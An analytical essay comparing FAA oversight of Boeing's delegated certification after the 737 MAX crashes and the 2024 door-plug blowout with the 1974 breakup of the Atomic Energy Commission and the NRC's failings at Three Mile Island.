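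The inspector general made 16 recommendations for fixing what auditors called a "failing system", according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's 'failing system' of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). The FAA set target dates between September 2025 and March 2028 for most of its responses. Nine years before the recommendations, the inspector general's office had criticised the FAA for spending its limited attention on minor paperwork errors when overseeing delegation. The inspector general and the NTSB reached similar conclusions through separate inquiries, so the missing bolts were probably not just bad luck in an otherwise sound oversight system.

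### Did the FAA check too late?

The blowout seems to suggest that the FAA concentrated on final sign-off while faults arose earlier on the line, and some of the evidence supports this. In 2019 the FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, so the FAA itself gave this aircraft its final approval. By then, wall panels hid where the bolts should have been. Officials would have had to take the cabin apart to find the fault, and with no record that the door plug had been removed, they had no reason to try. After the accident, the FAA added audits at critical points in production, which was a sensible response to faults that later work hides.

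But the 76 audits at Renton show that the agency did not examine only finished aircraft. More inspectors on the line would also have had little chance of catching this mistake, because somebody closed the plug during a period of about 90 minutes one evening, in a factory producing at least 30 aircraft a month.

The FAA had a much better opportunity in the years before, when it could have rejected another ineffective correction to the removal procedure. Boeing revised the procedure in June 2024 and now lets only specially trained staff start a removal record. The FAA mainly failed to connect its findings and follow them up, and earlier checks alone would not have fixed that. Replacing a company employee with an official at the final signature also helps little if neither can see the fault.

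### The production cap

In January 2024 the FAA barred Boeing from increasing MAX production beyond 38 aircraft a month. The agency wanted the company to put safety and quality ahead of speed, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing had been building 30 to 38 a month before the blowout, and about 52 before the crashes of 2018 and 2019. The cap therefore kept Boeing from returning to its pre-crash rate but did not force an immediate cut.

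Restricting growth made sense for safety. Boeing lost many experienced workers during the MAX grounding and the pandemic, then hired rapidly from 2022 to raise production. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25% and 30% over a decade. The NTSB found that Boeing had not formally assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce.

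The cap was also a sanction, and probably a stronger one than a fine. A company can pay a fine and carry on as before, but a production limit costs it more the longer it lasts, and Boeing had to satisfy the FAA to end it. Boeing had more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order at the end of April 2026, so it had a strong reason to build faster. A cap can also hurt airlines that did nothing wrong, because they may have to wait longer for new aircraft.

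The FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 737 Max jets a month from October 2025 and approved an increase to 47 in May 2026. AviationPros says the October decision lifted the cap, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* says output was still capped at 42 the following May. Either way, Boeing went through an FAA review before the latest increase, and the agency said its inspectors had conducted "extensive reviews" of the production lines. Those reviews may well have been extensive, but the FAA had given itself until March 2028 to finish correcting the oversight weaknesses that the inspector general had identified.

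Boeing has permission to build 47 a month, but slow wing production has delayed its efforts to stabilise output at that rate, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has said that Renton could not build 57 a month "with our current safety and quality processes", which is one reason Boeing has added a production line in Everett, Washington. Boeing now aims to reach 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

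## How was delegation reformed, and why did Boeing get its authority back?

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) reports that Congress had long encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which Congress passed in December 2020 after the 737 MAX crashes, left delegation in place but restricted how the FAA may use it. Several of its provisions respond to particular failures in the certification of MCAS.

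### What Congress changed

Under the ODA programme, companies had come to choose their own unit members. Since 1 January 2022, companies that design aircraft or their engines have needed the FAA's approval for each new member they nominate. The agency has 30 days to decide, and it can rescind an approval at any time and for any reason. It must also set minimum qualifications, taking into account a candidate's technical skill, moral character and any recent record of serious enforcement action. The Act also required the FAA to check airliner manufacturers' existing unit members against the new standard.

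These powers would have helped in the earlier case where a manufacturer took nearly a year to suspend an engineer whom FAA staff wanted removed. They do less to prevent undue pressure, because an approved member still depends on the company for a salary.

The limit on delegation applies to any design feature whose failure, alone or combined with others, could be hazardous or catastrophic. Before the FAA delegates a compliance finding or the review of a safety assessment for such a feature, it must validate the underlying assumptions about how people will behave. It may then delegate the work as before. The FAA can skip this validation for any task it considers routine.

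This rule would have made the FAA examine the four-second assumption before delegating the stabiliser safety analysis, because Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as hazardous. The FAA's engineers might have accepted the figure anyway, since it came from the agency's own guidance. The exception for routine tasks also relies on officials to notice when a system is unusual, which they failed to do with MCAS.

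The disclosure rules fit MCAS most closely. A manufacturer seeking a type certificate for an airliner must tell the FAA about:

- any system that changes the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail;
- any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic;
- any handling quality that would break the rules without the help of software.

The manufacturer must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter what it has already submitted. If it is amending an existing certificate, it must list all the new systems and changes it knows of in a single document at the start. The pilots' manual must describe any system like MCAS and explain what to do when it fails.

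Boeing would have had to report the enlargement of MCAS in March 2016. The pilot's slow reaction in the simulator in 2012 probably counts too, though a company could argue that one pilot's performance did not materially alter its assessment. The duty falls on the manufacturer and does not require a unit member who learns of such a result to take it to the FAA.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing had at least $200 million at stake in its Southwest contract, so a single $1 million fine would have been a weak deterrent. The sanction for individuals may be a stronger one, because the FAA must revoke the airline transport pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on the company's behalf. Losing the certificate could end a technical pilot's career, but an engineer may not hold one.

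The Act also barred supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a unit member's work for the FAA, and violators face civil penalties. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* lists new whistleblower protections among the main provisions. These gave employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers the protection against retaliation that airline employees already had.

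### What the FAA has carried out

Congress wrote the limit on delegation into the statute that lets the FAA delegate, so the limit did not depend on a new regulation. The FAA was late in carrying out provisions that required it to write a rule or convene a panel. One of these provisions concerned safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding hazards and reducing risk before an accident. The Act requires each manufacturer's system to include confidential employee reporting and a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority.

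| Step | Deadline under the Act | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Convene an expert panel on airliner manufacturers' ODAs | January 2021 | 1 March 2023 |
| Deliver the panel's report | Late November 2023, 270 days after its first meeting | 26 February 2024 |
| Issue the final rule on safety management systems | About January 2023 | 26 April 2024 |
| Manufacturers adopt these systems | December 2024 | Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 |

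Boeing had agreed to adopt a safety management system in its 2015 settlement with the FAA. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had audited the system only once, in June 2021, six months after Boeing implemented it. Boeing's representatives told the auditors that violations found in its factories went into a separate quality system that was not connected to the safety management system. A company could therefore have an approved safety management system that did not take account of problems on its production lines.

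In September 2022 the FAA ordered companies with ODAs to report allegations of interference. Boeing published the necessary changes to its procedures in June 2023. Before then, it took almost six months on average to tell the agency about an allegation, and afterwards it took no more than seven days. But its reports still left out details that officials needed to judge whether the company had investigated properly.

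The FAA was also slow to resolve allegations. Of the 34 the auditors reviewed, it had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average. The ban on interference is much less effective if a unit member has to wait more than a year to learn whether the agency believes her.

### The expert panel's findings

The Act specified a panel of 24, including NASA and FAA staff, airline employees, union representatives and people from other companies with ODAs. A finding needed the support of ten members and a recommendation needed 18, so neither the unions nor the manufacturers could pass either alone. The panel published its conclusions in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024).

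The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and its unions. It also held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees ranging from line workers to a board member, and then developed criteria for evaluating the answers. The mostly qualitative method was suited to learning whether employees understood and trusted Boeing's procedures, but not to measuring how often anyone suffered retaliation. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal staff had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

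The panel made 27 findings. It observed a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of Boeing on safety culture. Employees, including unit members, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing's written safety management procedures followed international standards, but they were complex and kept changing, and many employees did not understand their own part in them.

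The panel's findings on the independence of Boeing's ODA staff were more favourable. In 2021 Boeing had moved the unit's administration away from its design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could consult. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. Experienced staff had also left during the pandemic, and the panel worried that those who remained had less time to train newer engineers.

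Executives' pay gave them only a small direct incentive to improve safety. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022. It also noted that Boeing changed its policy in August 2023 from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", although the Act requires a code of ethics to rank safety highest. The pay formula is the more serious concern, because a company can change a slogan without changing how it rewards its managers.

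The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) and said it was tracking the completion of each.

### Why the first attempt to return authority failed

On 26 November 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the FAA decided that only its own employees would issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. According to the travel blog View from the Wing, the agency said it would retain this authority until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes". Boeing's ODA unit kept its other functions, including those related to design.

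For the 787, the FAA began by keeping the authority to certify four specific aircraft, according to the Daily Times' *New Boeing 787 Inspections Signal Tougher FAA Oversight*. In February 2022 it took over certification of all 787s. Shepardson and Johnson (2022) reported that it would retain this authority until Boeing's processes "consistently" produced 787s that met its design standards. The conditions for both models were sensible, but neither included a numerical threshold, so nobody outside the agency could tell when Boeing had met them.

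In August 2023, FAA oversight officials asked for authority over both models to go back to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. But the DOT Office of Inspector General analysed the same official's data on final 737 inspections and found that the average number of issues per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three in total.

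Better inspectors could also have found more faults, so the rise does not prove that Boeing's work was deteriorating. But it contradicts a claim of steady improvement, unless the FAA could show that its inspections had changed. The agency had carried out only three 787 inspections before making the request, far too few to show a trend.

When the auditors asked for the FAA's criteria for returning authority, officials said the criteria existed but could not produce them. The managers who supported the return did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure at Boeing. Yet FAA managers had identified the final inspection as the point where pressure was most likely, because it is the last step before Boeing can deliver an aircraft.

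Senior officials had not approved the request when the Alaska Airlines door plug blew out in January 2024. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes the loss of authority to that accident, but the FAA had already been issuing the MAX certificates for four years when it happened. In October 2024, the inspector general recommended that the agency set "specific and measurable criteria", with input from the team that oversaw Boeing's ODA, before returning the authority, and the FAA agreed.

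### How Boeing got it back

The Act lets the FAA require corrective action before it returns a withdrawn authorisation, but sets no standard the company must reach. It also required the agency to report to Congress, within a year of the panel's recommendations, on whether Boeing could safely perform all its delegated functions. In May 2025, three months after that deadline, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. The renewal did not by itself restore Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787.

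Boeing regained part of that power on 29 September 2025, when it and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternating weeks. Manufacturing Dive reported that the FAA had proposed more than $3.1 million in fines against Boeing earlier that month. The proposed fines were for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, so they are weak evidence about the company's work when the alternating weeks began.

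The FAA based the decision partly on a review of Boeing's production quality and partly on making better use of its own inspectors' time (FAA, 2025). Inspectors freed from final inspections could watch critical stages of assembly and check whether employees felt able to report problems. The second reason is strong even if Boeing's inspectors are no better than the government's, because the FAA's own final check had not caught the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

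On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing would issue all the certificates from 20 July. According to FAA (2026), the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" during the previous eight months whether Boeing or its own staff issued the certificates. It promised to continue its inspections and audits and to keep assessing Boeing's safety culture.

### What the alternating weeks could show

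This was a much better test than the evidence of 2023. Boeing and the FAA were certifying aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so a general improvement or decline in production would have affected both sets of results. If Boeing's unit members had routinely overlooked defects that government inspectors reported, the two sets of findings should have differed noticeably.

However, the FAA did not explain what it had counted. "Production quality findings" could mean the defects that each side's inspectors recorded, in which case similar totals suggest that they were about equally thorough. The phrase could also mean problems that FAA audits found in the factories during each side's weeks. Similar results would then show that quality had stayed steady, but would be little evidence of how well Boeing's unit members inspected. The FAA published no totals, no measure of severity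 and no definition of "comparable".

Boeing also knew whether its own staff or the FAA would be in charge each week. It could in principle have presented its most troublesome aircraft when its own staff were in charge, or taken special care while the FAA was comparing results. No evidence suggests that it manipulated the schedule, but assigning aircraft at random would have ruled this out. A more direct check would have been for FAA inspectors to re-examine some of the aircraft that Boeing had passed and count the problems its staff had missed.

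The trial was too short to compare how often each side missed rare but serious faults. Boeing had permission to build 42 MAX aircraft a month for most of the trial, so each side might have certified about 170 of them in eight months. Suppose that in every 1,000 aircraft, FAA inspectors would miss one dangerous fault and Boeing's would miss three. The chance that neither side would miss any among its 170 aircraft is

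0.999¹⁷⁰ × 0.997¹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.51.

These rates are invented. Even if Boeing's inspectors were three times as likely to miss such a fault, the trial would have about an even chance of producing no example. Common defects are easier to compare, because inspectors find enough of them for a large difference to show up within months.

View from the Wing concludes from the FAA's comparison that having government inspectors do the job would not improve safety. That may be true of ordinary final inspections, but the trial took place while the FAA was deciding whether to give Boeing the job permanently. It does not show how unit members will behave after that decision, when Boeing wants to deliver more aircraft.

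When Boeing last did this work alone, it could submit an aircraft for inspection at any time, which sometimes left unit members too little time to examine it. FAA inspectors guarded against this by requiring Boeing to schedule inspections. Keeping that requirement for Boeing's own staff would be a simple safeguard. Reports of undue pressure during Boeing's weeks would also have been useful evidence, but the FAA's announcement included none.

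Neither the announcement that began the trial nor the one that ended it included a pass mark. The FAA may have set one internally after accepting the inspector general's recommendation. Publishing one before the trial would have made the result much more convincing, because an agency that defines "comparable" after seeing the figures can accept almost any difference. In 2023 an official had already described a rising number of issues as steady improvement.

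Even a perfect trial of this kind would not test Boeing's fitness to approve designs. A correctly built MAX with the original MCAS matched its approved design, so it could have passed in either the FAA's week or Boeing's. To test Boeing's design findings, FAA engineers would have to repeat a random sample of them without seeing the unit members' conclusions, then count how often the two sets of conclusions differed.

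## Why was the Atomic Energy Commission split?

The argument about the 737 MAX was largely over who assessed the plane's safety. At the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), government staff reviewed the safety of each proposed reactor, but critics objected that the agency was also trying to promote nuclear power.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the AEC, gave the government a near-monopoly of nuclear technology and put weapons first, according to the NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially, so a safety regulator would have had no companies to license. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, traces the idea of putting development, production and control in a single agency to an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union had declined to support. On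 1 January 1947 the AEC's five commissioners took over the wartime bomb factories and laboratories.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that peaceful atomic power was already possible, and two months later he asked Congress to let private companies help develop it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors if they had a license from the AEC. It also gave them more access to the AEC's technical data, but did not allow them to own nuclear fuel.

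The AEC therefore had to develop reactors, encourage utilities to buy them and decide whether each one was safe. Combining these jobs made practical sense in 1954, because most of the people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, and a separate regulator would have had no commercial plants to regulate. But the AEC had also committed itself to results, announcing plans even before the law passed to build five experimental reactors in five years. One of them, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened on schedule in late 1957 as the country's first full-scale nuclear power station.

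### Separate staff under the same commissioners

From 1961, the AEC separated its regulatory staff from its developers. A Director of Regulation reported directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran the development programmes, so an engineer reviewing a reactor did not take orders from the people promoting it.

The commissioners, however, were still responsible for both promotion and regulation, and left day-to-day regulation to the director, as the Senate Committee on Government Operations explained in 1974. The 54 people who managed safety research worked on the development side of the agency, under the general manager, and contractors did the experiments, mostly at laboratories the AEC owned. If a regulator doubted a cooling system, he had to rely on colleagues who had a reactor programme to protect to arrange the experiment that might confirm the doubt.

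The Senate committee called the Regulatory Division "weak and undernourished", and the committee's own budget figures partly support this. In 1969 the AEC spent $9 million on regulating nuclear power, less than 4% of its combined spending on regulation and civilian reactor development. By 1974 spending on regulation had risen sixfold to $54 million, or 14% of the total, while the number of plants operating, under construction or planned had risen from 104 to 247. The AEC was therefore correcting its neglect of regulation before Congress abolished the agency, though from a very low base.

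Congress supervised the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which drew its members from both houses and dated from 2 August 1946, the day after President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act. Its members generally wanted the technology to succeed. They had supported building the hydrogen bomb, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after two of them, which capped the industry's liability for a nuclear accident. Careful licensing mattered more under the cap because owners would pay for less of the harm an accident caused.

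People also moved between the committee and the agency it oversaw. James Ramey became the committee's executive director in 1956, and President Kennedy nominated him as an AEC commissioner in 1962. According to Power Magazine, he served until July 1973 and became a major power at the agency. The move gave the AEC a commissioner who knew the subject and the law well, but it also made a disagreement between the AEC and the committee less likely to expose a safety problem.

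### Radiation limits and Calvert Cliffs

In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California, attacked the federal limit on the public's exposure to radiation, an average of 170 millirem a year. They calculated that if the whole population received that dose, about 17,000 more Americans would develop cancer each year. They later raised the estimate. The AEC replied that nuclear plants exposed people to only a small fraction of the limit.

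The two sides disagreed partly because the scientists were talking about the radiation the rules allowed, while the AEC was talking about the smaller amount the plants released. But if releases were already that low, a stricter rule would cost the industry little. In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would keep the dose to a plant's neighbours to about 5 millirem a year. The following year a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated fewer deaths than Gofman and Tamplin had, but agreed that the 170-millirem limit was higher than necessary.

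Both men said the AEC had punished them by cutting their research. The AEC both funded their work and set the limits they attacked, so outsiders could not easily tell a punishment from an ordinary budget decision.

The AEC's next defeat came in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC wrote rules that kept this work to a minimum. Its licensing boards had to weigh an environmental effect only if somebody raised it at a hearing. If another agency had approved an effect, such as a plant's discharge of warm water, the boards could treat the matter as settled.

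Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC. In the summer of 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh the environmental costs and benefits of each plant itself, whether or not anyone objected.

The ruling is weaker evidence of a conflict between promotion and safety than it may appear, because it concerned the environment more than reactor accidents, and an agency with no promotional duty might also have resisted work outside its expertise. Still, the AEC wanted plants to open on time, and its narrow reading of the law suited that aim.

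James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman that August, accepted the ruling and added staff to handle the extra licensing work. In October he told an industry meeting not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political battles. The agency's leaders could evidently step back from promotion without a new law, although a later chairman could have reversed the change.

### The core cooling hearings

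A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Nobody had tested such a system in a full-size power reactor, so the AEC relied on computer models and small experiments. In tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, the emergency water unexpectedly escaped through the break with the steam before it could cool the simulated core.

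The tests gave the AEC good reason to doubt its models, although they did not prove that a real system would fail, because the apparatus was far smaller than a power reactor. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling, which the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups challenged in individual licensing cases. The AEC then moved the dispute into a single national hearing, which ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973 and included six months of sessions.

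The union's researchers had expected no support from inside the nuclear programme. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (posted in 2019), a chapter by Daniel Ford, one of the union's leading participants, opens by recalling their surprise at finding some. Many of the staff they met at Oak Ridge, the AEC's laboratory in Tennessee, and at its reactor testing station in Idaho held views "quite divergent" from the AEC's official position. The AEC's opponents had an interest in finding such allies, but several laboratory experts also expressed doubts about the cooling models when questioned at the hearing.

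Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, had written to Schlesinger early in 1972 that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. He later recalled Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post at the end of 1973. His views on safety may not have been the only reason, because he had also championed a type of reactor that the AEC did not favour.

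The AEC adopted its final rules in December 1973. They lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations. The long public hearing and the stricter rules that followed suggest that the agency did not care only about the industry. But its own contractors had held these doubts all along, and outsiders had to bring them into the open.

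### How the energy crisis produced a bill

President Nixon's first plan to reorganise energy policy, in March 1971, would have left the AEC largely intact. A new Department of Natural Resources would have controlled the policy and funding of the AEC's research, but the agency would have kept its operations and identity. The bill died in committee.

In June 1973 Nixon proposed breaking up the AEC. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would take over its laboratories and reactor programmes and combine them with research on coal, oil and other sources of energy. A separate Nuclear Energy Commission would license and regulate nuclear plants.

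Although criticism of the AEC's safety work had grown in the two years between the plans, the Senate Committee on Government Operations said the change came about because energy research had become more important to the government and the administration wanted to make the best use of the AEC's existing staff and facilities. Once that staff and those facilities were to serve all forms of energy, licensing nuclear plants no longer fitted in the same agency.

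Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States in October 1973. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to consider ERDA separately from his more controversial plan for an energy department, so that ERDA could be approved quickly. His officials told the Senate committee that they needed the new agency to run a five-year, $10 billion research programme.

Supporters of nuclear power could accept the split because their research would continue in a larger agency, and licences from an independent regulator would be easier to defend. The AEC recommended that President Gerald Ford sign the bill, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). Holifield, who had been impatient with Weinberg's worries, sponsored the bill in the House.

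Supporters of the split also hoped for faster licensing. The country had 43 reactors in 1974, and forecasts put the number at 1,000 by 2000. The number of licences was already doubling every two or three years. The Senate committee expected the new regulator's staff to gain early experience of new designs by licensing some of ERDA's demonstration reactors, which would help them approve the commercial versions faster.

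Environmental groups wanted a regulator with adequate powers. They also feared that ERDA would favour nuclear power, because most of its staff and money would come from the AEC. In its 2014 account, the NRC said that the industry and antinuclear activists had both welcomed its creation, for different reasons. The industry could hope for quicker approvals and the activists for more refusals, but no agency could satisfy both.

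### What the safety critics changed

The administration's bill would have done little to reform regulation. According to the Senate committee, it would have renamed the AEC, kept the Regulatory Division as it was, and let the existing commissioners stay on without a vote in the Senate. The committee rewrote this part of the bill after hearing from both sides. Its main changes were to:

- require the Senate to confirm every commissioner, and limit how far one party could dominate the commission;
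- replace the single Director of Regulation with three directors of equal rank, for reactor safety, the security of nuclear materials, and safety research;
- give the regulator its own research managers and guaranteed access to ERDA's laboratories;
- penalise officers and employees of nuclear companies who failed to report dangerous defects.

The last of these was a duty to tell the regulator what a company knew. The final Act kept this duty for directors and responsible officers. Boeing's unit members had no such duty when they learned that a pilot had responded slowly to MCAS in a simulator test.

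The separate office for nuclear materials addressed a problem that the dual mandate had not caused. A recent internal AEC study had found that the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands was "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft, partly because the Regulatory Division paid more attention to reactor safety. Removing promotion from the agency would not have changed that priority, so the committee gave security its own director.

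The first purpose of the bill that split the AEC, according to the budget office's memo to President Ford, was to consolidate energy research. The second was to separate promotion from regulation, which the memo called "a reform long sought by many groups". *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, a law review article published soon afterwards, set out to examine the criticism that had "motivated" the agency's abolition. No commercial reactor had suffered a disaster by then, although the split is commonly attributed to a safety scandal. The accident at Three Mile Island was still more than four years away.

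Wellock and Boyle, the historians of the NRC and the Energy Department, wrote the first detailed account of how the law passed. Boyle also rejects a single cause, telling the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) that their book covers "the various factors" behind the AEC's abolition. The energy crisis probably explains why Congress acted when it did, and the safety disputes probably explain why it wrote a stricter law than Nixon had requested. The two causes overlap, because the core cooling hearings ended only three months before the oil embargo began. Without the disputes, though, fewer members of Congress would have cared whether the new regulator differed from the AEC in more than name.

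### What went to ERDA and what went to the NRC

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two agencies opened the following January. Congress named the regulator the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The White House file gives the expected staff and budgets.

| | ERDA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Nuclear weapons, reactor development, uranium enrichment, and research on other energy sources | Licensing and regulating commercial reactors and nuclear materials, and research in support of this |
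| Leadership | One administrator, with a deputy and six assistant administrators | Five commissioners |
| Employees | 7,124 | About 1,900 |
| Budget for fiscal year 1975 | $4,193 million | About $140 million |

ERDA was still made up largely of the old AEC. The AEC's programmes accounted for about 90% of its expected budget and brought with them about 85,000 contractors' employees, who are not included in the table. The Senate committee had tried to protect other kinds of energy by declaring that no technology should have "unwarranted priority", but ERDA still spent heavily on nuclear power. In October 1977 ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy.

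The NRC got more money than the AEC's regulators had ever had. The Senate committee expected spending on operations to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in a year, with the largest increases in reactor safety and safety research. The commissioners also had some protection from the White House. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the president could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not hold any other job.

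Nearly all of the NRC's first employees came from the AEC's Regulatory Division, and they kept applying the AEC's regulations, including the new rules on emergency cooling. The first chairman, the former astronaut William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner since 1973, according to the NRC's *William A. Anders, Chairman*. This continuity was hard to avoid because 43 plants needed supervision from the first day, and the NRC would have had great trouble finding people outside the AEC who could read a reactor's safety analysis.

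The NRC could now decide which safety questions to study, but the laboratories that could answer many of them belonged to ERDA. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also remained until Congress abolished it in 1977.

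## Did the split make nuclear regulation independent?

The NRC had been open for just over four years when a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, lost much of its cooling water and about half of its core melted. At about 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. When an emergency system began pumping in water, the operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut the flow.

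The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, compared the inquiries into the Three Mile Island accident in *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*. It reported that several studies had concluded that the radiation had a negligible effect on local people's physical health. But the accident severely embarrassed the NRC. The AEC's hearings on emergency cooling had focused on the sudden break of a large pipe, but at Three Mile Island a small leak and a few wrong decisions were enough to destroy a reactor.

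### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same thing had nearly happened 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut the emergency water. But the reactor was running at only 9% power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the reactor suffered no damage.

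In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators might make this mistake. The next month a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned that it could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and urged his company to send plants clear instructions. Neither the company nor the NRC warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

The NRC's failure to use the information it had is poor evidence that it was still promoting nuclear power. A letter to operators would have cost the industry almost nothing, and an agency that wanted reactors to succeed would have had good reason to send one.

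### What the Kemeny Commission found

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its tasks included evaluating the NRC's licensing, inspection and enforcement procedures as they applied to the plant. The Kemeny Commission took more than 150 formal depositions, heard witnesses under oath, and reported in October 1979.

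The commission found that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. The agency could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected many reactors, and a new plant could then get its licence before anyone had solved the problem. The commission suspected that the label had become a convenient way to put off difficult decisions. It also found the NRC reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences. In its view, the agency had sometimes "erred on the side of the industry's convenience".

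Both habits suited the industry, but they could have had other causes. Rebuilding a finished reactor is expensive, and an overworked staff will postpone hard questions whatever it thinks of nuclear power. However, the commission also saw the AEC's outlook in key officials below the commissioners, which is plausible because the agency had taken nearly all its first employees from the AEC.

The commission's other criticisms had less to do with promotion. Utilities, suppliers and NRC staff worked so hard to comply with complicated regulations that, in the report's words, "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety". The agency's reviews concentrated on equipment and on large pipe breaks, which automatic systems have to handle within seconds. A small leak develops more slowly and leaves more to the operators, whose training and control rooms had received much less attention.

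The NRC also collected an enormous amount of information about plant incidents but had no systematic way of searching it for signs of danger. GAO criticised this in 1978, but the agency had not corrected it by the time of the accident. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse was the kind of warning such a search should have found.

The commission could not work out what the five NRC commissioners were supposed to do, and found that the commissioners were unsure themselves. The offices below them communicated badly. Congress may have contributed to this in 1974 by putting three directors of equal rank in charge of those offices.

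The report concluded that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety "with its present organization, staff, and attitudes". The split had removed a legal duty to promote nuclear power, but Congress could not change attitudes by law, and giving the agency a single mandate did not ensure that anyone read the incident reports.

### One administrator or five commissioners?

The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. The president would appoint the administrator with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them at will.

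The NRC had meanwhile hired a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead its own inquiry, which reported in January 1980. Rogovin also favoured a single administrator, but he put more weight on the absence of management than on any lingering wish to promote the industry. Carter's *Message of the President* (1980) cited the inquiry without naming it, and described five equally responsible commissioners dealing separately with office directors who ran their own "independent fiefdoms". GAO judged the investigations "generally consistent", though some had gone deeper than others.

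Carter kept the five commissioners and gave their chairman more power. Under his reorganisation plan, the commissioners would still make policy and rules and decide individual cases, because he thought these tasks benefited from group discussion. The chairman would run the agency day to day and act alone in an emergency, which the law had not allowed. The heads of the main offices would report to the chairman or, if the chairman chose, to the agency's executive director, but they could go directly to any commissioner if they believed the agency was neglecting a critical safety issue. Boeing's unit members would have benefited from a similar channel to the FAA.

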